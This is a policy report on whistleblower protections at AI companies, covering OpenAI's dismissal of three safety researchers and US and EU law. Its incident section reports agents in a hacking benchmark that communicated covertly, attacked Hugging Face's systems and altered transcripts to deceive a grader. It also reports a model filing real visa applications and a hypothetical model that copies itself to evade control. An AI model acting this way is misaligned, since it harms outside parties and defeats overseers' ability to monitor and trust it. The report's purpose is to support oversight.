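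Employees who are dismissed for raising a concern can also lose shares. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, meaning that the employee earns them gradually over several years. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years. If dismissed after one year, the engineer would keep $300,000 of them and lose $900,000. If raising a concern at that point carries a 10% risk of dismissal, the expected loss is $90,000, not counting lost salary, while the benefit of preventing an accident goes mostly to other people. Vested shares are safer, but staff at a private company can usually sell them only when the company permits it.

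At OpenAI, even vested shares were at risk. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he had to choose between nearly $2 million in vested equity and the right to warn the public. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After press coverage, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, and it released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause.

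In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", they wrote, in a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In the full text, which VentureBeat reprinted, the signatories asked companies for four commitments:

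- to stop forbidding criticism about risks, or punishing it by withholding vested pay
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff criticise the company openly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would judge whether the other channels had failed. A group of senators also questioned OpenAI about its employment practices in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 policy not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. These changes largely met the first request, but they did not settle what staff may tell outside experts, which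 became the central dispute at OpenAI two years later.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, so that people can check what a model is doing, largely by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable.

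OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI did not describe the information or name the procedures.

The researchers replied on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They added that the company was still drafting its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood.

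Each of the three says OpenAI gave a different reason. Korbak wrote on X that the company had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

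Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to do so for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new Astra model might be harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them. Among other things, they asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside organisations and to keep its promise to host outside auditors.

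OpenAI responded on 9 October. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It told *Fortune* there had been a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

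Later in the month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but many people use them as a routine precaution, and neither side can use the deleted messages to prove its account.

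The central facts were still not public at the end of October. Constantin reported that the House Democrats had asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November, but individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer a letter. If the researchers sent protected documents to people with no right to see them, OpenAI may have applied an ordinary rule. If colleagues had long done the same without penalty, the rule may have been a pretext, or the company may have tightened it without telling anyone. A dated copy of the rule and a record of similar cases would help distinguish these explanations.

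In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with two other campaigners, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. All three writers help AI whistleblowers and are arguing for outside regulation. They note that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing raises a fair question about OpenAI's commitment, but it does not show the reason for the dismissals.

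Outsiders have faced the same difficulty in earlier disputes, where the employer also held most of the evidence. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company's complaints about him included discussing the future of AI policy with a think tank, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

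The effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. Employees who know exactly which rule a colleague broke can avoid breaking it and still report dangers. If they have to guess, they may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak and the two other dismissed employees say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but the three are not a neutral source on this.

Measuring how many staff keep quiet about their concerns would require a survey that published how it chose its respondents, and even then the most frightened staff might not reply. Petitions are weaker evidence. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 petition on the speed of AI development. Many staff will evidently take a public position when hundreds of colleagues do the same, but signing a petition is much safer than telling an outsider about a particular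 failed test.

### Secrets worth protecting

OpenAI also had good reason to worry about its own staff. On 30 September 2026, the day before news of the dismissals broke, it found a recording device behind a television in a conference room. Someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company added a camera, which later recorded an engineer entering the room and checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and informed the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

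The criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The reported allegations do not connect him with the three researchers or with any safety concern. The case is evidence of an insider threat, but it does not help determine whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly.

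Companies may respond to such cases by letting fewer people see sensitive information, as researchers recommended in DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026). This makes theft harder, but it also means fewer people can notice a danger. The engineer in the invented case discovered the self-copying model only because staff could read the logs of an unrelated trial. Narrower access also makes an anonymous report easier to trace, and the cameras and message monitoring used to catch spies can also identify an employee who spoke to an evaluator.

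Employees can often give a warning without disclosing most of what a thief would want. An engineer can report that a model copied itself in four sessions, and explain how to repeat the test, without revealing the weights or the training method. This does not work when the secret itself is the source of the danger. An employee who fears that a new design will make a model's reasoning unreadable can hardly explain why without describing the design.

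A company can let outsiders assess its safety work from inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's safety work in a secure environment on its premises. The programme's protocols cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. METR's inclusion eased dismissed researchers' fear that OpenAI would end its partnership with the group. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that.

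If an employee can approach an assessor without first asking a manager, the concern reaches someone who understands the evidence and does not answer to the executives launching the product. However, OpenAI still controls the assessor's access and decides whether to release the model.

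## Whistleblower law in the United States and the European Union

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for making certain reports. Most of these laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and few laws yet prohibit the release of a dangerous AI model. An employee who tells the government about illegal dumping is therefore usually better protected from dismissal than one who tells it that a new model can escape its developer's control.

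Suppose the engineer who found the self-copying model works in California, and a contractor testing the same model gets the same result. The company reads both reports and releases the model anyway. It has followed its published safety policy, made no false statements and missed no legal deadline, so the release is lawful. The engineer and the contractor each write to the state's attorney general. Within a week the company dismisses the engineer and cancels the contractor's contract.

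The table shows how each would fare under six sets of rules. The last four rows assume that the rules apply to their work and that they report to an authority the rules recognise.

| Rules | Engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Unprotected, because nobody broke a law | Unprotected, and outside the law in any case |
| California's SB 53 | Protected if the job includes managing such risks and the danger is catastrophic | Unprotected |
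| New York's general law | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Same as the engineer |
| Illinois's general law | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Doubtful, because the law covers employees |
| Federal bill (not in force) | Protected if the company also failed to respond appropriately | Same as the engineer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected if there is reason to suspect a breach of the EU's AI Act | Same as the engineer |

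### California's general law

Most people who work on frontier models are in California, so LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for them. The section protects employees in every industry who report a problem to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The main condition, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), is that the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a federal, state or local law or rule. An employee who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected. The section also forbids employers to punish someone they merely suspect of reporting.

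The engineer cannot point to a broken law, so section 1102.5 does not help. Judges in many states have separately ruled that employers may not fire people for reasons that violate a clear public policy, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer can rarely predict whether a court will apply this rule to a given case.

Trade secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. If the engineer's logs contain trade secrets, the company might be able to sue the engineer as well as dismiss them.

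A case against Elon Musk's company xAI may test the older California rules. In June 2026 a former engineer sued in a state court, alleging that xAI had fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The Russian news site Ferra.ru (2026) dates the dismissal to September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on AI safety to senior managers. SB 53 was not yet in force then. If he relies on section 1102.5, he may find it easier to connect bias with an existing law than a danger that no law mentions.

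### What SB 53 added

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and sets stricter rules for "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law made some dangerous conduct illegal. A large developer must now follow its own published safety framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and all developers covered by the law must report certain incidents to the state. Any employee in California can report a breach of these rules under section 1102.5. If the company had read the engineer's logs and then announced that its model could not copy itself, the engineer could report that statement. The duty to follow a framework helps less when the framework is vague, like most of those that Stelling and colleagues scored.

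SB 53 also created section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which protects some reports of lawful dangers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following:

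- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The self-copying model fits the last description, but the engineer still needs reasonable grounds for connecting four odd sessions with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this threshold may deter people from reporting, because the risks are new and hard to quantify. A danger to 49 people would not qualify, nor would a danger to hundreds in separate incidents. A human-directed cyberattack would fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it did.

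Section 1107.1 protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition could be read to include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide. The engineer, who found the problem in the logs while investigating a slowdown, might not be covered. The contractor is not covered under either reading, although LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could ask a court to treat them as an employee.

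Protection also depends on who receives the report. A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with authority to act. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, and "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. If California law governed the contracts of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, section 1107.1 could protect a warning to their managers about a catastrophic risk, but it would not protect a conversation with METR about the same risk.

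Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The reporter receives monthly updates on the investigation and the board receives quarterly ones, so executives cannot lawfully keep a report from the directors for long. The law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter. Employees need only good faith to use the process, but they need reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. LawAI points out that an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished them.

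California's SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask the court to order the company to stop, and the burden of proof can shift to the employer. The state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of revenue for a developer that just meets the law's revenue threshold for "large". Other breaches of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

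A legally protected report may still have no effect. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company act differently. The engineer could therefore get the job back without the company having to withdraw the model.

### How late amendments narrowed SB 53

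Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, limited the new protection to covered employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. California's legislature does not publish who asks for changes to a bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

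Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi said that companies feared insiders would reveal proprietary information, and that more people would misuse the protection if too many qualified for it. LawAI adds that staff responsible for managing risks are likely to send better-informed reports. The argument about secrets is strong for disclosures to the press but weaker for a confidential report to the attorney general, who does not compete with the company.

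Critics replied that people in other jobs may be the ones who notice a danger. The Public Press reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and that developers often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). American laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees. California's own expert report had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy backed an early draft of the bill but were disappointed by the final version.

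The Public Press also concluded that SB 53 protects most safety reports only after someone has died or been injured, but the statute's wording, which Kodama and Chen quote, does not support this. Section 1107.1 protects reports of a danger even if it has not yet hurt anyone. Most of the "critical safety incidents" in the law do require actual harm, but the whistleblower protections use that list to determine which employees are covered and do not limit what those employees may report to the incidents on it.

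### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 in most respects but relies on the state's existing whistleblower law to protect staff. That law covers people who reasonably believe that an activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." It has no 50-casualty threshold, and a danger of serious harm to one person can be enough. It also covers contractors, so both people in the example would have a claim if they worked in New York.

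Illinois also protects employees without an AI-specific law. Its general whistleblower statute covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The engineer would qualify, but the contractor might first have to persuade a court that the job counted as employment.

These general laws offer broader protection to people who report dangers that break no law than California's AI-specific law does. For now, they help relatively few employees of frontier developers, because most of those employees work in California.

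### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No single US federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate protections for workers in industries such as railways and food, and the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only federal government employees.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced a bill for the AI industry, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S.1792. The House version is H.R.3460. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

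- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology
- a breach of federal law connected with AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act. They would be protected if they reasonably believed what they reported, even if it proved wrong. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

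Workers could not waive these rights in any agreement, and companies could not force them into private arbitration first. This would let the engineer defeat a confidentiality agreement after making a protected report, but it might not help a colleague who reads the same agreement, believes it and stays silent. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), a critique of the bill, recommends copying a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. That rule forbids companies to impede reports to the SEC, whether or not a company's contract actually silenced anyone.

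The words "failure to appropriately respond" are the bill's main weakness in the engineer's case. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, say that no other federal whistleblower law has such a condition, and they would delete the phrase. The engineer would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. A company might argue that it deserves a chance to fix a problem before an employee goes to the government. The bill could address that concern more clearly by setting a period for the company to respond, instead of leaving courts to interpret "appropriately".

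Their amendments, published in July 2026, would also extend the bill to staff of outside evaluators. An evaluator at an organisation such as METR may see that a developer has reported test results selectively. Because the developer does not employ or pay that person, the unamended bill would not stop the developer from retaliating. A 2002 law on corporate fraud had a similar gap. In 2010 two senators, one of them Grassley, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law. Many failed because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary and not for the listed company itself. Congress then amended the law.

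Gitau and colleagues also want back pay to include shares explicitly, since courts disagree about whether unvested shares count. Suppose the engineer earns a salary of $250,000 and another $300,000 a year in vesting shares, and wins after a year without work. Double back pay would be $500,000 if it covered only the salary and $1.1 million if it covered both. Their other main proposals are:

- protection for reports that a company has broken a state AI law
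- fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison for individuals who retaliate knowingly and wilfully
- a presumption, which the employer could rebut, that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, as California already provides
- temporary permission to stay and work for foreign employees whose visas depend on the employer
- protection for going public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent, except with classified information

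The fines would greatly increase deterrence. A fine of 1% of revenue would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion, compared with California's $10,000. Protection for public disclosure would be new in American law, and companies are likely to resist it most, because journalists have no duty to protect trade secrets.

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, whose chairman received a supporting letter from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Smulison describes both bills as still pending in *The Future of AI Regulation*, an undated article for a group that campaigns for them. They will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as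 an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote.

A bipartisan draft of June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, could help some employees through its section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If that included SB 53, California employees could lose the rules that make a company's breach of its own safety framework reportable.

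### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in specified fields. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can report internally or go directly to a public authority, and they may go public if nobody acts in time or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes a whistleblower must prove that it had another reason, and no contract can remove these rights.

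Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that this protection would begin in August 2026, the month the European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The Directive still protects only reports of legal breaches, but the AI Act makes more of the serious dangers unlawful. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its accompanying Code of Practice lists loss of control among them. An engineer or contractor in Paris could argue that a company broke the Act if it released a self-copying model without dealing with the problem.

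An engineer in California would have less protection, even though the Act binds any developer that offers its models in the EU, because the Directive protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. Section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal, state and local rules, so a report that the company broke only the Act would probably not qualify.

The Code of Practice may partly fill this gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta did not sign the Code. The chapter commits signatories not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information, acquired through work for the company, about systemic risks. The commitment is not limited to employees, to Europe or to lawbreaking. However, companies make it to regulators, so a worker dismissed in California might be unable to enforce it in court.

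The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has an online tool for whistleblowers. This spares them from having to work out which national authority is responsible. The Office could help potential users decide whether to trust the tool by regularly publishing, without identifying anyone, how many reports it receives, how many it investigates and how many lead to action.

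### Thirty whistleblowers

Past whistleblower cases offer some evidence about what these laws need to do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from the Government Accountability Project's and Wikipedia's lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, news articles and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the reports. Because some facts were missing, the paper gives many results as ranges. For example, if 17 people certainly suffered retaliation and the record is unclear for three more, the range is 57% to 67%.

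| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, often among others | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made the first report internally | 50% |
| Made the first report externally | 50% |
| Made the last report externally | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
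| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

Four of the 30 received death threats, but whistleblowing helped the careers of 17–30%. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Many had to overcome fear of retaliation (43–83%), doubt that anyone would act (40–83%) or social pressure (47–77%). Doubt that anyone will act matters for SB 53 because a law against retaliation does not help an employee who expects the attorney general to be powerless.

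The shift from internal to external reports suggests that people often report externally after an organisation has failed to respond. Beri and Baker cite another study that found the same pattern in a sample that, unlike theirs, was not biased towards famous people. A law that protected only internal reports would therefore leave many whistleblowers unprotected when they most needed protection.

These figures are not estimates for whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their lists contain only successful and well-known cases, and 73% of the cases come from the United States. The lists omit people who gave up, were not believed, or were silenced early by an employer. Omitting the silenced would lower the figure, but retaliation can itself make a case famous, which would raise it. The sample is also small. Even if it represented a larger group fairly, 17 cases out of 30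 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI. The most contentious is to pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission already pay 10% to 30%. Beri and Baker suggest a larger share for AI whistleblowers, unless the fines are very large, because AI staff may give up unusually lucrative careers.

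Beri and Baker's 30 cases offer little evidence on whether paying whistleblowers works. Only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so money may have played a modest role in the sample because it was seldom available. The other evidence they cite is stronger. A review of experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report, although the experiments disagree on whether payment weakens moral motives, and the SEC's programme led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

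Rewards can also attract weak reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips and other reports in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to only 47 people. Its whistleblower team has 30 to 50 staff, which means at least 500 reports per person each year. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little damage if the office rejects them reliably, so they call for plenty of staff. An AI office would also need people who can rerun a test on a frontier model, who are scarcer than people who can read accounts.

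The scheme is poorly suited to the central problem of AI whistleblowing. The reward is a percentage of a fine, and a company pays no fine for a dangerous but lawful release, so the engineer and the contractor would receive nothing. Rewards might be too small even for a clear breach. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000 for each one, while an engineer dismissed after one year could lose $900,000 in unvested shares, as in the earlier example. Beri and Baker recognise that rewards need high sanctions to work, but warn that suddenly introducing a very generous scheme could make companies resist other rules, such as audits. The federal bill does not offer rewards.

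### Anonymous reports

Beri and Baker also recommend letting people report anonymously, either through a lawyer or on a secure website. Only four people in their sample (13%) sought anonymity, but the sample is a list of famous names, where anonymous sources are less likely to appear. The low figure is therefore not evidence that whistleblowers do not want anonymity. All four obtained it at first and two later lost it, but four cases are far too few to show how well anonymity protects people.

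Anonymity also has drawbacks. An official cannot easily question an unknown source, and the details of a report may reveal who wrote it, as they can on a company's internal reporting line. A lawyer can help by relaying questions and answers, and can advise on how much detail to include. Some whistleblowers go public to protect themselves, since an employer may hesitate to punish someone whom journalists are watching. In California, section 1102.5 also covers employees whom the employer only suspects of reporting lawbreaking, so an employee whose anonymity fails does not have to show that the company knew who sent the report.

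Beri and Baker also recommend an advice service for people still deciding whether to report. It could tell them whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the rules. An engineer unsure whether a test result amounts to a risk of 50 casualties could consult it before reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the nonprofit that published Gitau and colleagues' proposals, already runs a private version called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

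## Incident reports, government testing and outside evaluators

Information about a dangerous model can reach the authorities even if no employee dissents. A law may require the company to report an incident, a government institute may test the model, or the company may let an outside evaluator examine its evidence. These channels spare employees much of the risk of retaliation, but they depend on what the company detects and what it agrees to show.

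### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they learned to leave messages for each other in a store of software packages that they all used. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

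The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would check their transcripts to confirm that they had used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the grader worked. Some also found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small trials of this technique.

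According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. On 20 July it linked the activity to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

### When each authority would have learned of it

The table shows the deadline for reporting to each authority, assuming the incident counted under its rules and the reporting period began on 20 July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so their dates are hypothetical.

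| Rules | Recipient | Deadline | Latest date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 23 July | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | 23 July | Similar to California's |
| EU Code of Practice | European AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
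| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 4 August | $1 million per violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU deadline is two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A company that signed the Code must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

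OpenAI may not have owed California a report. SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The altered transcripts might qualify. Kodama and Chen note that deception does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was a test of hacking. OpenAI could still argue that a few small trials did not raise the risk of a catastrophe.

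The EU duty is also open to dispute, because the AI Act regulates models on the European market and about 90% of the transcripts in the investigators' largest dataset came from an internal OpenAI model. The Commission could not impose fines under the Act until August 2026, after the deadline in the table had passed.

OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before every date in the table. The longer delay was the eight days between the start of the break-in and the first sign that OpenAI had noticed it. Reporting deadlines generally run from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly can report late without breaking the law. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, one of whose models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this only in late September and told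 the police in early October.

Confidentiality encourages companies to be candid in incident reports. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would also be useful to someone suing the company. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised summaries, and the AI Act obliges EU officials to protect trade secrets. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials did anything with a report.

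SB 53 partly makes up for its narrow triggers. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Officials could learn of a danger this way before anyone is hurt, although the company writes the summary. The law also lets the public report incidents to the office.

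### Federal reporting in the United States

The federal government defines incidents more broadly than California does, but reporting is voluntary. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and it looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. This would probably not be a critical safety incident in California, because it involved no injury and no apparent deception.

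The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling companies to report such behaviour and remedy it immediately. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called this a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but its first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force put Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the defence department, in charge of building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users' tricks for getting around a model's safeguards).

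The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, so both the visa applications and the Hugging Face break-in appear to qualify. The agencies also invited reports of near-misses, which can reveal a recurring weakness before it causes an accident. In the invented case, the engineer whose model copied itself in four sessions would have an obvious official category for the finding, but the company would still decide whether to report it.

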